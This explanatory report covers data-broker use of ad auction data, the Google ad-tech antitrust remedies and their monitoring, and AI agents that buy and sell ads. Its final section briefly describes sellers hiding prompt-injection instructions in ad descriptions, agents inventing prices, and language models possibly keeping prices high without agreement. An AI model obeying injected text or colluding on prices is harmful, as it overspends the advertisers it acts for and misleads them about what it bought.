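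Ireland has moved slowly as well. Its Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's auctions in May 2019. ICCL sued the commission for failing to investigate the auctions' security, and lost in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024. In September 2026, the commission fined Google €403 million over location data used in ads, a problem first flagged in 2018 (Rijo (2026), in *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018*).

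### The losing bidder that kept the data

Mobilewalla, an American data broker, bid in auctions on behalf of its clients. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, it saved the bid requests even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms prohibited this. Mobilewalla estimated that between January 2018 and June 2020, about 60% of its consumer data came from exchanges. In that time it collected more than two billion advertising IDs. In 2019, over 273 million of them came with a location.

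The FTC alleges that Mobilewalla drew virtual boundaries around places and looked up which phones had been inside them. It drew them around maternity clinics to find pregnant women, and around nurses' homes to help a client recruit the nurses for a competitor. After the 2020 protests over George Floyd's death, it estimated protesters' race partly from the places of worship they had visited.

Because Mobilewalla kept the data indefinitely, it could search for people who had attended an event years earlier. Users can't consent through an app's pop-up to a use that nobody has thought of yet. Mobilewalla also bought data from suppliers, some of which collected it from thousands of apps. It typically checked three to five of a supplier's apps, once, to see whether they disclosed the sharing to users. When a potential client objected that an app had not named Mobilewalla, an employee replied that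 if the client wanted specific consent from Americans, "This deal is dead."

The FTC announced the case and a proposed settlement in December 2024, so no court has tested these allegations. The commissioners approved the final order in January 2025 by four votes to one. It forbids Mobilewalla from collecting data from auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. The FTC had never before alleged that collecting auction data for other purposes was unfair. The exchanges' contracts already banned the practice, but a ban helps only if the exchange discovers the breach and acts on it. According to the complaint, Mobilewalla kept gathering location data until news outlets exposed it in 2022.

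### Limits on selling the data

The order binds only Mobilewalla. Broader American rules have mostly targeted sales to foreign governments and the companies they control. In April 2025, a Justice Department rule began to restrict transfers of bulk personal data to companies linked to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. Lit explains in *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape* that 100,000 advertising IDs or IP addresses count as bulk data, even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. Mobilewalla collected about 2 billion of these identifiers.

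A separate law bars data brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans to four foreign adversaries. In February 2026, the FTC wrote to 13 brokers to remind them of it, because some had offered information about who serves in the armed forces. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Orrick (2026).

California has gone further and now lets its residents ask registered brokers to delete their data through a single state website. Brokers had to start complying in August 2026, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026), and Rijo counts 575 brokers on the platform. The state defines brokers broadly, but a bidder that secretly stores bid requests is unlikely to register.

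The US government also buys this data, and rules against foreign buyers do not prevent it from doing so. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* reported in March 2026 that the border agency had bought phone location data from the advertising industry. Some of that data came from real-time bidding, according to an internal document cited in heise online's *US border protection used online advertising data for mobile phone surveillance*.

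### Sending less data

The industry's legal defence is that IAB Europe writes a standard and each company is responsible for its own conduct. Its commercial defence, as Lit summarises it, is that people get free content in exchange for their data. The IP addresses in the data also help buyers spot fake audiences such as Methbot's.

These arguments support sending some data to some companies, but they don't explain why every losing bidder needs a precise location and a lasting ID. An exchange can remove such details before it sends the request. According to The MediaGrid's *Device Object*, the exchange removes the IP address and advertising ID when a user has opted out, so a bidder that ignores the opt-out receives neither. But the phone's coordinates aren't among the details listed as removed, and they could still place the phone in the clinic. An exchange that removes more than its rivals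 also risks losing buyers who want the data.

Google's Privacy Sandbox was an attempt to keep data on the user's own device. Google meant its tools to replace third-party cookies, small files that let ad companies recognise the same browser on different sites. One tool, Topics, worked out a reader's interests inside the browser and shared only broad categories. Another, Protected Audience, ran part of the auction in the browser, so that advertisers could aim ads at earlier visitors without following them from site to site. A third, IP Protection, hid internet addresses behind intermediary servers.

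Google had planned to disable those cookies in Chrome by 2022, but it repeatedly postponed the change and abandoned it in spring 2025, according to Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025). That October, it retired all three tools and several others, citing "low levels of adoption" in its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*. Low adoption was predictable while cookies still worked, because a company that switched would have given up data that its competitors kept.

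Google could have forced the switch by turning cookies off. But rival ad companies feared that this would leave them dependent on Google, which would still have had plenty of data from its own services. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had therefore obtained commitments from Google about how it would make the change. AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI* reports that the authority released Google from those commitments on the day Google retired the tools.

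## What have courts and competition authorities changed?

By early December 2026, European authorities had fined Google more than €3 billion over its ad technology and a US court had found that it held two illegal monopolies, but nobody had made it sell anything. The most detailed attempt to change how its auctions work is the second, remedies phase of the US case. Judge Brinkema could order Google to sell a business (a structural remedy) or to change its conduct (behavioural remedies).

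Much of the argument was about the link between AdX and DFP. Advertisers who use Google Ads bid mostly through AdX, and AdX offered its real-time bids in full only to publishers that used DFP. A publisher that left DFP therefore gave up a large group of bidders. Brinkema had ruled that Google illegally tied the two products.

### What the Justice Department asked for

The Department of Justice wanted Google to sell AdX. Its *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would have given Google 180 days to identify the code a buyer would need, another 180 to sign a contract and 90 more to close the sale. The total is about 15 months, but moving the exchange off Google's systems would have taken longer. The draft provided for fines if the whole transition lasted more than five years.

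Google would also have had to publish DFP's final auction logic, the code that determines which ad wins an impression and at what price. This included the software that adjusts bids and sets floors by reserve price optimisation, and the rules for weighing auction bids against ads the publisher has sold directly. Publishers could then have read the rules for choosing their ads, and a company building a rival ad server could have reused the code. If competition had not returned after three years, Google might have had to sell the rest of DFP, according to PPC Land (2026).

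The department expected supervision to remain necessary after a sale. It asked for ten years of restrictions, a judgment lasting five years beyond that, and a trustee who could read all the source code. Montoya (2026) reports in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the department also wanted Google to pay half its revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund to help publishers switch ad servers.

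AdX's 20% fee, which Brinkema had found to be higher than a competitive market would allow, was part of the case for a sale. In its *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025), the Department of Justice argues that behavioural rules would let Google keep collecting the higher fee while everyone waited for competitors to appear. Tim Craycroft, a Google executive, did not accept at the trial that the company needed to change the fee.

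### What Google offered

In May 2025, Google proposed to send AdX's real-time bids to rival ad servers, let publishers set different price floors for different bidders again, and promise never to rebuild First Look or Last Look (Google, 2025). A trustee would check compliance for three years. The government's side had conceded at a hearing that this "would absolutely address our concern about the prior illegal conduct." It wanted further remedies because ending the old conduct would not bring back the competitors that had left the market.

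Google offered more as the case went on. By the final briefs in November 2025, it had accepted six years of monitoring and promised that bids would have the same speed and data quality whichever route they took. The Department of Justice reports that Google's executives made new pledges while testifying and that the company made more after the trial, including a promise that Google Ads would not discriminate when bidding. The department has an interest in crediting its own lawyers, but Google's drafts support its account, since an earlier version left out Google Ads and the latest covers it.

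### What Brinkema ordered

On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected all the structural proposals and accepted most of the behavioural ones (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Her requirements apply worldwide for six years.

| Requirement | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| AdX must send real-time bids to Prebid and to rival ad servers | Publishers can reach Google's advertisers without using DFP |
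| DFP must connect to Prebid | Bids from other exchanges reach DFP on the same terms as AdX's |
| Google Ads may not favour Google's own exchange or ad server | Google's advertisers compete for impressions wherever they are on sale |
| Publishers may set a different floor for each bidder | Unified Pricing Rules end |
| Google may not use First Look or Last Look | Neither advantage returns |
| Google must share data on winning and losing bids, and document how DFP picks a winner | Publishers can check why an ad won |

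Suppose a publisher with a rival ad server has bids of $2.10 and $2.40 from two exchanges. An advertiser on Google Ads would pay $3, but that bid doesn't reach the publisher. The order requires AdX to send it through Prebid, so the publisher earns 60 cents more. If the bid arrives after Prebid's timer has run out, the publisher still earns only $2.40. *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new connections therefore have to be "functionally equivalent" to Google's own. It quotes Rajeev Goel, PubMatic's chief executive, who warns that a connection alone doesn't create choice. Goel isn't neutral, because PubMatic runs a competing exchange and is suing Google, but it's still true that a publisher gains nothing from a late bid.

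A court-appointed monitor will decide whether the connections meet this standard, with help from a technical committee of independent experts. Digiday's *The DOJ faces growing calls to coordinate Google antitrust remedy efforts* reports that a lobby group, Movement for an Open Web, had asked for a single committee to oversee both this case and the separate Google Search case.

The order leaves out much of the market. According to Rijo, the draft judgment doesn't cover mobile apps, in-stream video or internet-connected television. Websites received less than half of the spending in the ANA's latest breakdown, so the judgment doesn't cover most of the money in that sample. It also doesn't cover DV360, the buying tool in which Google ran Project Poirot. Montoya adds that Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed rules against retaliation. Those rules could have helped the monitor, who will rely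 partly on complaints from publishers that still get much of their income through Google.

### Why she did not order a sale

Brinkema agreed with the Justice Department that a remedy should end the monopolies, which Google had disputed. Her objections to a sale were mostly practical, and PPC Land lists four of them:

- There was no obvious buyer, since a company such as Microsoft would face an antitrust review of its own.
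- The market could change a great deal during a sale that took three to five years.
- Appeals would delay any relief.
- Small publishers that use DFP free of charge could suffer if a break-up disrupted the service.

Montoya, who criticises the ruling, also reports two legal reasons for it. Brinkema accepted Google's argument that courts don't order sales to remedy an illegal tie, and she did not think a break-up should be used to assure competitors that a company will never reoffend. She also considered that AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display ads, which made a long restructuring look riskier.

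The lack of a buyer is the least convincing of these reasons. Interested companies testified, and as Montoya points out, they could not commit to buying AdX before inspecting it. The department also had internal documents in which Google staff concluded that a sale was feasible. At the trial the staff distanced themselves from these conclusions, and one called his document "brainstorming". The concern about small publishers is stronger, because a failed sale would have harmed them though they had done nothing wrong.

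In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". The other judge is Amit Mehta, who decided the search case. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed a brief in favour of a break-up. The government's two antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

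### The clauses still in dispute

Brinkema told the two sides to write the final judgment together. On 2 October 2026, they filed 41 pages that, according to Rijo, show their rival wordings side by side in square brackets. The government wants Google to open AdX within six months, and Google wants twelve. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the US could wait up to 24 months, or longer if local law requires it. The two sides also disagree about who should get which data and how much power the monitor should have. The government included a section on enforcement, which Google left out because it considers it unnecessary.

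Google wants to add a clause to the judgment stating that the rules for Google Ads don't rest on any finding that the tool has market power. The clause would change nothing in the auctions, but it could help Google in other lawsuits.

They do agree on how the main connection will work. Google will write and publish an adapter, and any copy of Prebid that includes it can request bids from AdX, unless someone has changed the copy in a way that degrades the signals or forces Google to make changes on its side. This is a sensible way to avoid thousands of custom connections, but it means that rivals will depend on code written by the company under supervision.

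Brinkema had not signed the judgment by 6 October, and it seems that she still had not signed it, and nobody had appealed, by early December. It takes effect 60 days after she signs, and she wrote in her opinion that she expects Google to finish the work within 15 months. If she signed at the end of 2026, Google would have until about spring 2028. The department has left open the possibility of appealing for a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) estimates that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months.

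The search case is about a year further along and gives some idea of what to expect. In September 2025, Mehta imposed six years of behavioural remedies, including data sharing and a technical committee, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also required Google to announce material changes to its search ad auctions, so that it could not quietly adjust them to raise prices. This requirement could expose a change on the scale of the 2019 switch to first-price auctions, but smaller adjustments may not count as material.

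Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the ruling during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). A few weeks later, the government appealed for stronger remedies (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) is dated 21 October, and the appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing. Appeals can therefore delay behavioural remedies too, which weakens one of Brinkema's reasons for preferring them.

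### Europe's fines and promises

The French competition authority acted first. In June 2021, it fined Google €220 million for using DFP and AdX to favour each other, and made Google's promises about data access and compatibility with rivals binding for three years. The European Commission later concluded that Google had abused its position from 2014 to 2025. If the Commission is right, those promises did not end the abuse, although they covered only part of the conduct.

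Montoya reports that the American plaintiffs presented evidence that Google had broken remedies imposed abroad for the same practices, and that Brinkema gave this evidence little weight. The department's brief cites two other broken commitments, which are less relevant because neither concerns ad auctions. Google received a $22.5 million penalty in 2012 for violating a privacy settlement with the FTC, and a €250 million French fine in 2024 over commitments about news publishers' rights.

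The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Its decision describes much of the conduct in the American case, and also Poirot, which Brinkema did not count as illegal. That November, Google offered behavioural commitments much like those the American court later ordered. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin called the offer "entirely useless", according to PPC Land. In January 2026, Google asked the EU's courts to annul the Commission's decision. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has indicated that a structural remedy appears necessary. When Brinkema ruled, the Commission had still not decided what Google must do.

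By itself, the €2.95 billion fine for an abuse that lasted eleven years gives Google little reason to change. The Justice Department calculates that more than €8 billion in earlier EU antitrust fines equals about one month of profit for Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the same measure, this fine is less than two weeks of profit.

The EU also has a law that doesn't depend on proving an abuse, the Digital Markets Act. Since March 2024, it has required Google and a few other large platforms to give advertisers, free and on request, daily information about what they paid for each ad and what the publisher received. If the publisher objects, the advertiser gets an average instead. The difference between the two amounts shows what the companies in between kept, which would have helped PwC's auditors where Google handled the whole sale. But the duty covers only the designated companies, not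 smaller exchanges and resellers, and knowing the fees doesn't explain why a particular bid won.

### Suits for damages

Private lawsuits may cost Google more than the fines. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the Virginia findings bind Google in the combined suits of publishers, advertisers and others (Koenig, 2025, *Google Liable Again As DOJ's Ad Tech Win Extends To MDL*). These plaintiffs don't have to prove the monopolies again, so they mainly have to show how much they lost. Texas and other states are also seeking financial penalties in a separate case.

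Competing ad companies have also sued. PubMatic, Index Exchange and OpenX filed suits in 2025, and Teads followed in August 2026. Teads alleges that rival exchanges would have sold 6.88 trillion more impressions between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid on them as widely as other buying tools do.

If those impressions had sold for $2 per thousand and the exchanges had kept 10%, they would have lost roughly $1.4 billion in fees. American antitrust law triples damages, which would bring the total to about $4.1 billion, somewhat more than the Commission's fine. The price and the fee are assumptions, the number of impressions is one company's allegation, and each exchange can claim only its own share. Unlike a fine, damages grow with the harm, so a company that expects to pay them has a reason to stop the harmful conduct early.

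### How long it took

The table follows six practices from their first use. Its date for First Look comes from Index Exchange's complaint, as reported by PPC Land.

| Practice | First use | When outsiders learned of it | US ruling | Time from first use to ruling | US remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Look | 2010 | While in use | Illegal, April 2025 | About 15 years | Ban, not in force before December 2026 |
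| Last Look | Around 2015 | While in use | Illegal, April 2025 | About 10 years | Ban, not in force before December 2026 |
| Dynamic revenue share | Around 2015 | Details at the 2024 trial | Illegal, April 2025 | About 10 years | Ban, not in force before December 2026 |
| Unified Pricing Rules | 2019 | May 2019 | Illegal, April 2025 | About 6 years | Removal, not in force before December 2026 |
| Project Poirot | 2017 | Details at the 2024 trial | Not counted as illegal | – | None |
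| Project Bernanke | By 2015 | April 2021 | No finding of illegality | – | None |

Google had dropped First Look and Last Look years before the ruling, so the bans on them only prevent Google from bringing them back. Publishers are still waiting for Unified Pricing Rules to end and for access to AdX's bids outside DFP.

The government sued in January 2023, more than twelve years after First Look was introduced. The court then took three years and seven months to rule on both liability and remedies, which is slow for a market whose auction rules change every few years but not unusual for a case this size.

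Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Publishers knew that Google was using three of the four practices that Brinkema condemned, but they had no good alternative to DFP, so publishing the auction rules earlier would probably not have helped them much. It could have helped the outside buyers who lost auctions to Bernanke, because they didn't know they had anything to complain about.

### Can a monitor see inside the auction?

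The two sides seem to contradict each other about the testimony. According to the Justice Department's brief, all but one of the witnesses from other companies said that competition would not return if Google kept DFP and AdX. The exception was the head of the website wikiHow, which gets 10% to 15% of its revenue from a licensing deal with Google. According to Google, all the government's fact witnesses said that Google's remedies would restore competition if the company followed them. The government's lead economist also told Brinkema that a sale would be unnecessary if behavioural remedies were well designed and enforced.

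Both accounts can be true, because Google's is conditional. The witnesses doubted that anybody could make Google follow the rules. One publisher expected it to comply with the literal terms of an order while evading its purpose. The government's lawyer, Matthew Huppert, predicted that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way", The Current reports.

The department's brief lists seven ways Google could recreate the old effects, such as slowing down bids on their way to rivals, removing useful data from the messages, charging more for outside connections or sending fewer bids through them. Google's economist, Andres Lerner, testified about fifteen such mechanisms and conceded that there might be others.

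Some of these would be fairly easy to catch. A monitor could send identical test requests to AdX through DFP and through Prebid, time the replies and compare the data fields. Google would have to recognise the tests to cheat on them, and the monitor could make that difficult by copying real requests.

Google Ads' bids are harder to check, because the order allows them to differ when that serves the advertiser's goals. Suppose Google Ads bids 5% less for impressions from a rival ad server, and Google explains that those impressions lead to 5% fewer sales. The monitor couldn't verify this by reading the code, since the low bid follows correctly from the low sales prediction. It would need an experiment in which Google Ads buys similar impressions at random through Google's ad server and the rival's, and the sales from each are counted.

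If one impression in 10,000 leads to a sale, a test with a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5% difference needs about 6,300 sales, or 63 million impressions, on each route. At $2 per thousand impressions, that costs about $125,000 per route, which Google could easily afford. A monitor with the power to order experiments could therefore answer a question no publisher could answer alone.

However, such a test measures only an average. When Google varied its AdX fee, the average stayed at 20% but the winners of individual auctions changed. A bidding tool could similarly lower its bids only when a rival was about to win. The monitor would have to test many kinds of impressions separately and repeat the tests when the software changed. How much of this the monitor can do depends on its powers, and the clauses that define them are among those still in brackets.

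Jay Himes, Jason Nieh and Ron Schnell studied the court order that ended the US antitrust case against Microsoft. They described overseeing it as "much longer and rockier than either Microsoft or the enforcers had anticipated", a passage the Department of Justice quoted in trial slides. They also observed that a company under such an order will naturally do as little as it can while appearing to act in good faith. Google can't easily dismiss this as an opponent's view, because Nieh was its technical expert in the ad tech trial.

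Google already had a way for publishers to use AdX without DFP, called AdX Direct. According to the department's brief, Google knew AdX Direct didn't work as well as the connection to DFP, but kept it running as a "concept for antitrust" purposes. The requirement that new connections be functionally equivalent is meant to prevent Google from offering another inferior connection.

A sale of AdX would remove Google's reason to cheat. If another company owned AdX, Google would gain nothing by keeping its advertisers' bids there, and Google Ads would probably bid on more exchanges, which some Google employees who worked on buying tools had wanted for years. The best argument for a structural remedy is that it would work even against methods of cheating that no monitor had thought of.

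But selling AdX would not make the auctions fully honest. Independent exchanges had been accused of raising price floors after seeing the bids, and AdX's new owner would have the same temptation. Google would also still own both Google Ads and DFP, and could use one to favour the other. The Justice Department recognised this, so it also asked for the auction code, a monitor and the option of selling DFP later. A break-up would have left less conduct to monitor, but the sale would have been long and uncertain.

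In its brief, Google argues against the break-up plan by noting that the government's technical expert admitted that Google's engineers understand the products better than he does. This is also a problem for monitoring, because the monitor will start with the same disadvantage.

Outsiders will be able to follow some of the results without seeing any code. If the order works, some publishers should leave DFP, and AdX should face pressure to lower its 20% fee. If neither happens, it will be hard to tell whether Google is evading the order or its competitors have failed to build a better product.

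## What changes when AI agents do the buying and selling?

In most programmatic campaigns, people choose the goals, sellers and budget, and bidding software buys the impressions. Advertising companies are now building AI agents to take over the people's work too. These agents plan a campaign, search for sellers and negotiate terms before any auction takes place. This work can take days. The industry also uses "agent" for software that runs inside the auction and has a few milliseconds to act. A person can approve a planning agent's purchase, but has no time to approve a decision inside an auction.

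Each design has its own standard. Scope3, Yahoo and other companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025, according to The Current's *A new agentic AI standard has the ad industry talking* (2025). AdCP defines the messages that buyers' and sellers' agents send each other. IAB Tech Lab, which maintains OpenRTB, finalised the standard for software inside the auction, its Agentic RTB Framework, in August 2026.

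| | AdCP | Agentic RTB Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Finds sellers, agrees terms, places orders | Proposes changes to a single bid request or bid |
| Time allowed | About a minute for a search, up to days for an order | Milliseconds |
| Who can refuse | The seller, or the buyer's own spending rules | The company that runs the auction |
| Human approval | Possible for each order | Possible only for the software, in advance |
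| Record | Orders, rule checks and later changes | The host need not report which changes it rejected |

### Permission to spend

AdCP lets an advertiser register a plan with a total budget, a split between types of ads and a list of policies. A separate program, the governance agent, compares the buying agent's actions with this plan and can approve them, deny them or attach conditions. It checks once before the search and again before the purchase. The seller has to request the second check itself, so a buying agent that has exceeded its budget can't avoid the check by falsely reporting that it passed.

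The approval is a signed message, according to AdCP's *Release notes*. It expires, and it names the buyer, the seller and the stage of the purchase, so an agent can't use an approval for one seller to buy from another. The buyer can also share a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the plan's exact contents. The seller doesn't normally see the plan, so it can't verify the code at the time. But if a dispute later forces the advertiser to produce the plan, anyone can recompute the code to find out whether this is the plan the governance agent checked.

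Human review is optional for most campaigns. The advertiser can require it for every action, or set an amount that the agent may reallocate on its own. In housing, lending, employment and pharmaceuticals, AdCP rejects any plan that turns human review off. Publishers can also require a person to approve orders. An example in Prebid's *create_media_buy* shows a $50,000 order waiting for approval.

Each agent also has to show whom it acts for. A publisher keeps a public file, AdCP's version of ads.txt, listing the agents that may sell its ad space. A buying agent identifies itself with an access token or a digital signature. A token works like a password, so anyone who steals it can place orders, whereas a signature also covers the contents of the order. Version 3.0 nevertheless made signed orders optional, except for companies that call themselves "AdCP Verified". Companies could give themselves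 that label by publishing their test results.

The spending checks also have gaps. Version 3.0 labelled them experimental, and only sellers that declare support for them take part. A governance agent can run in a mode that records violations without stopping them. Until version 3.0.1 added a field for the mode, an auditor could not tell from the log whether a violation had been blocked or only recorded.

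### A $40,000 purchase

Suppose a running shoe maker gives its agent a plan with a $50,000 budget. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow AdCP's instructions for buying ads.

| Step | What happens | What the advertiser can check | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | The agent asks sellers' agents for video ads aimed at American runners | The wording of the request | How each seller's agent interprets it |
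| Search | Three sellers reply with descriptions and prices | Whether each publisher has authorised that seller | Ad space that the sellers' agents left out |
| Negotiation | One seller offers $20 per thousand. The agent asks for 70% of ads to be viewable, and they settle on 60% | The first offer and the final terms | Whether the seller would have accepted less money |
| Purchase | The agent orders two million impressions for $40,000 | The order, the signed approval and the remaining budget | Whether another seller would have been better |
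| Report | The seller reports impressions, clicks and spending for each day | Its own sales, and a verification company's count if it pays for one | Whether a real person saw each ad |

This is much easier to supervise than an auction. One approval covers two million impressions, so a marketing manager could spend an hour reviewing it. Checking $100 worth of auction purchases one at a time would take weeks.

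The purchase can still go wrong in ways that a human buyer would probably avoid. Suppose the agent sends its $40,000 order and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If it sends the same order again, the seller can normally recognize the repeat by a code in the message. But a language model may redo the plan and produce a slightly different order. AdCP (2026) tells developers to treat this as a new purchase with a new code, so the seller could accept both orders, for a total of $80,000.

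The governance agent should block the second order, because only $10,000 of the budget is left. But the balance drops when the buying agent reports a completed purchase, so if it sends the second order before reporting the first, the balance may still be $50,000. A careful governance agent would set the money aside as soon as it approved an order.

Reports can mislead an agent too. Suppose the seller reports that the ads reached 100,000 people on each of seven days. The number of different people reached could be anywhere from 100,000, if the same people saw the ads every day, to 700,000, if nobody saw them on more than one day. Version 3.1 lets sellers state what period a figure covers and forbids buyers from adding figures together when that information is missing.

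After the campaign, the buying agent can send the seller a score, where 1.0 means that the ads performed as expected. This helps the seller choose better ad space next time. But a seller that receives a score of 1.2 also learns that the ads were worth more than the advertiser expected, and so has a good reason to charge more. Exchanges that used reserve price optimisation learned the same thing from advertisers' past bids.

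### Agents inside the auction

The Agentic RTB Framework lets one company run its software on another company's servers. A buyer or data provider packages its program in a container, a sealed unit that can run on any suitable machine, and gives it to an exchange. The exchange shows the program part of each bid request, and the program proposes changes. According to IAB Tech Lab's *Agentic RTB Framework* (2026), the supported changes are:

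- adding the user to audience segments
- switching a deal on or off, where a deal is a price arranged in advance between a buyer and a seller
- changing a deal's floor price or margin
- changing a bid
- adding measurements, such as how likely the ad is to be viewable.

Index Exchange's *What Is the Agentic Real-Time Framework (ARTF)?* puts the time for all this at under 10 milliseconds. These programs are unlikely to be language models. According to PPC Land, the example in the specification requests half a processor core and 256 megabytes of memory. That is far too little for a capable language model.

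Moving the software into the exchange saves time. MediaPost's *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying* reports that it cuts a round trip of 600 to 800 milliseconds by up to 80%. That saving is hard to interpret because the original round trip is longer than the "well under half a second" that Judge Brinkema gave for the whole process of selling an ad. A bigger benefit for buyers may be that they can consider more impressions. Buying platforms currently turn away many bid requests because evaluating them all would cost too much.

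The design could also protect readers' privacy. The program can normally communicate only with its host, which is supposed to remove private details the program doesn't need. Under this design, a company like Mobilewalla could not save bid requests on its own servers unless the exchange made an exception.

Advertisers lose some visibility in return. The host decides which proposed changes to apply and doesn't have to tell the program what it decided. It can also apply only some of the changes in a reply. Suppose a program proposes to switch off a deal with a $5 floor and switch on a better one at $8. If the host applies only the first change, the advertiser is left with neither deal and may not find out why it stopped winning.

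The host can also have a reason to reject a change. Suppose a buyer's program proposes cutting its bid from $6 to $5 per thousand impressions in a first-price auction that it would win either way. If the host is an exchange that charges a 10% fee, it earns 60 cents per thousand impressions if it ignores the proposal and 50 cents if it accepts. The buyer could detect this by comparing the price it paid with the bid its program proposed, but it may have to get the program's log from the exchange.

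Bedrock Platform ran its entire bidder inside Index Exchange in April 2026, and it signs its containers so that the exchange can verify them. A signature shows which program Bedrock supplied, but not what the exchange did with the program's output. Software that changes bids or margins partway through the chain also makes audits harder, as bid shading did in the example of matching 1,000 impressions.

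### What agents were buying in 2026

*Pioneering a more intelligent, human-centric advertising future*, from AgenticAdvertising.org, the organisation behind AdCP, dates the first purchase between two agents to 16 October 2025. The agents bought ad space from LG Ads with real money, under human oversight. PubMatic launched a system called AgenticOS on 5 January 2026 with live campaigns on internet-connected television, according to PPC Land's *How IAB Tech Lab plans to prevent agentic AI's fragmentation problem*. In June, PubMatic began letting partners run their models inside its auctions, and in August Magnite set out ways to do the same.

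Early on, companies were testing agents on separate tasks such as planning, buying and troubleshooting, a PubMatic executive said in AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*. PYMNTS's *Ad Industry Moves to Set Rules Before AI Agents Control Media Budgets* describes adoption of the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) as limited, with people still directing most ad budgets. The organisation behind AdCP has grown from 103 members to at least 116, according to the software company Fluency, but a company can join without buying anything through an agent.

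Agents can also buy ads without AdCP. The social network X now lets them create campaigns and move budgets directly, according to *Agentic Ad Buying via MCP* by the agency Davies Meyer. The agency advises advertisers to cap budgets and decide how much an agent may spend without a person's approval.

The tools differ in how much of this they enforce. AdCrunch, a small vendor, gives an agent all of its permissions or none, so an advertiser can't let the agent pause ads without also letting it change budgets. But AdCrunch creates every new campaign on Meta's platforms paused, so creating one spends no money. It also asks a person to approve each campaign plan, though according to AdCrunch's *campaign_plan_approve*, the person can approve a plan that is half-written or allocates more than the budget. Separate checks run before any money is spent.

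IAB Tech Lab's own buying agent can screen out vendors that the advertiser hasn't approved, and it repeats the check just before a purchase. The check is off by default, according to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices*. Large advertisers with compliance departments will probably turn it on, but a small business that uses an agent because it has no media buyers is less likely to know the setting exists.

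### The case for more transparency

A spokesperson for AdCP's backers told Digiday that the protocol makes buying more transparent by "eliminating intermediary bid streams". The buyer's agent deals with the seller's agent, which places the order in the publisher's ad server. In the shoe company's purchase, both sides would have the same order number and agreed price, whereas PwC's auditors had no such shared record.

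The records could also be easier to read. One seller's agent, made by Swivel, logs its full conversations with buyers' agents and everything it then creates in the ad server. A marketing manager who couldn't interpret a file of two million bids could read those conversations and notice that the agent had misunderstood the brief.

A contributor to ExchangeWire hopes that AdCP will correct a weakness of OpenRTB, which left small publishers to maintain files such as ads.txt without consistent enforcement. Under the proposal, exchanges and buying platforms would share responsibility for compliance. The seller's duty to request a spending check is an example of how this could work, since it makes the company receiving the money responsible for confirming that the agent may spend it.

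These benefits depend on buying directly, but AdCP also lets agents bid in auctions. Even a direct order is delivered as two million separate impressions, and the seller counts them. AdCP lets the buyer and seller agree in advance whose count decides the bill and how much invalid traffic is acceptable. This makes disputes easier to settle, but the company whose count they choose still has to recognise the bots.

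A conversation log is also better evidence of what the agents agreed to than of why they agreed to it, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

### The case for less

Mistakes are the simplest problem. IAB Tech Lab has already had to add a safeguard that stops agents from inventing prices. A spending check would catch an invented price that pushed the order over budget, but might miss one that was too high but still within budget.

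Persuasion is harder to catch. Sellers describe their ad space in ordinary language, and a language model reads the description. A seller can try many versions and keep the one that wins the most orders, or hide instructions to the model in the text (prompt injection). If the shoe company's agent pays $20 for ads that are worth $12, the order is still within budget and breaks no policy, so the governance agent has no reason to block it. Human buyers fall for sales talk too, but different pitches work on different people. If thousands of advertisers use the same model, a description that works on one of their agents may work on them all.

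Language models that trade with each other may also keep prices high without any agreement, as they did in pricing experiments.

History supports the argument about intermediaries. Ad networks used to buy space cheaply and resell it at a markup. Agencies' trading desks then did the same, and Digiday reports that exchanges and companies that package ad space for resale do it now. Scope3, one of the companies behind AdCP, shares a co-founder, Brian O'Kelley, with AppNexus, which helped build the current system. John Still of the trade publication ExchangeWire asked in PPC Land's *Ad tech industry debates agentic AI protocol amid transparency concerns*, "Is this just programmatic back again?"

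AdCP already standardizes how several new kinds of company can charge. Agents that supply data, produce ads, maintain lists of sites or check spending can charge a flat fee, a price per thousand impressions or a percentage of the advertiser's spending. Suppose a data agent takes 10% of the $40,000, an agent that produces the ads takes 5% and the governance agent takes 2%. Together they take $6,800, or $17 of every $100. This is less than the $31 that intermediaries took in the AdX example, but the company that runs the seller's agent will want a fee too.

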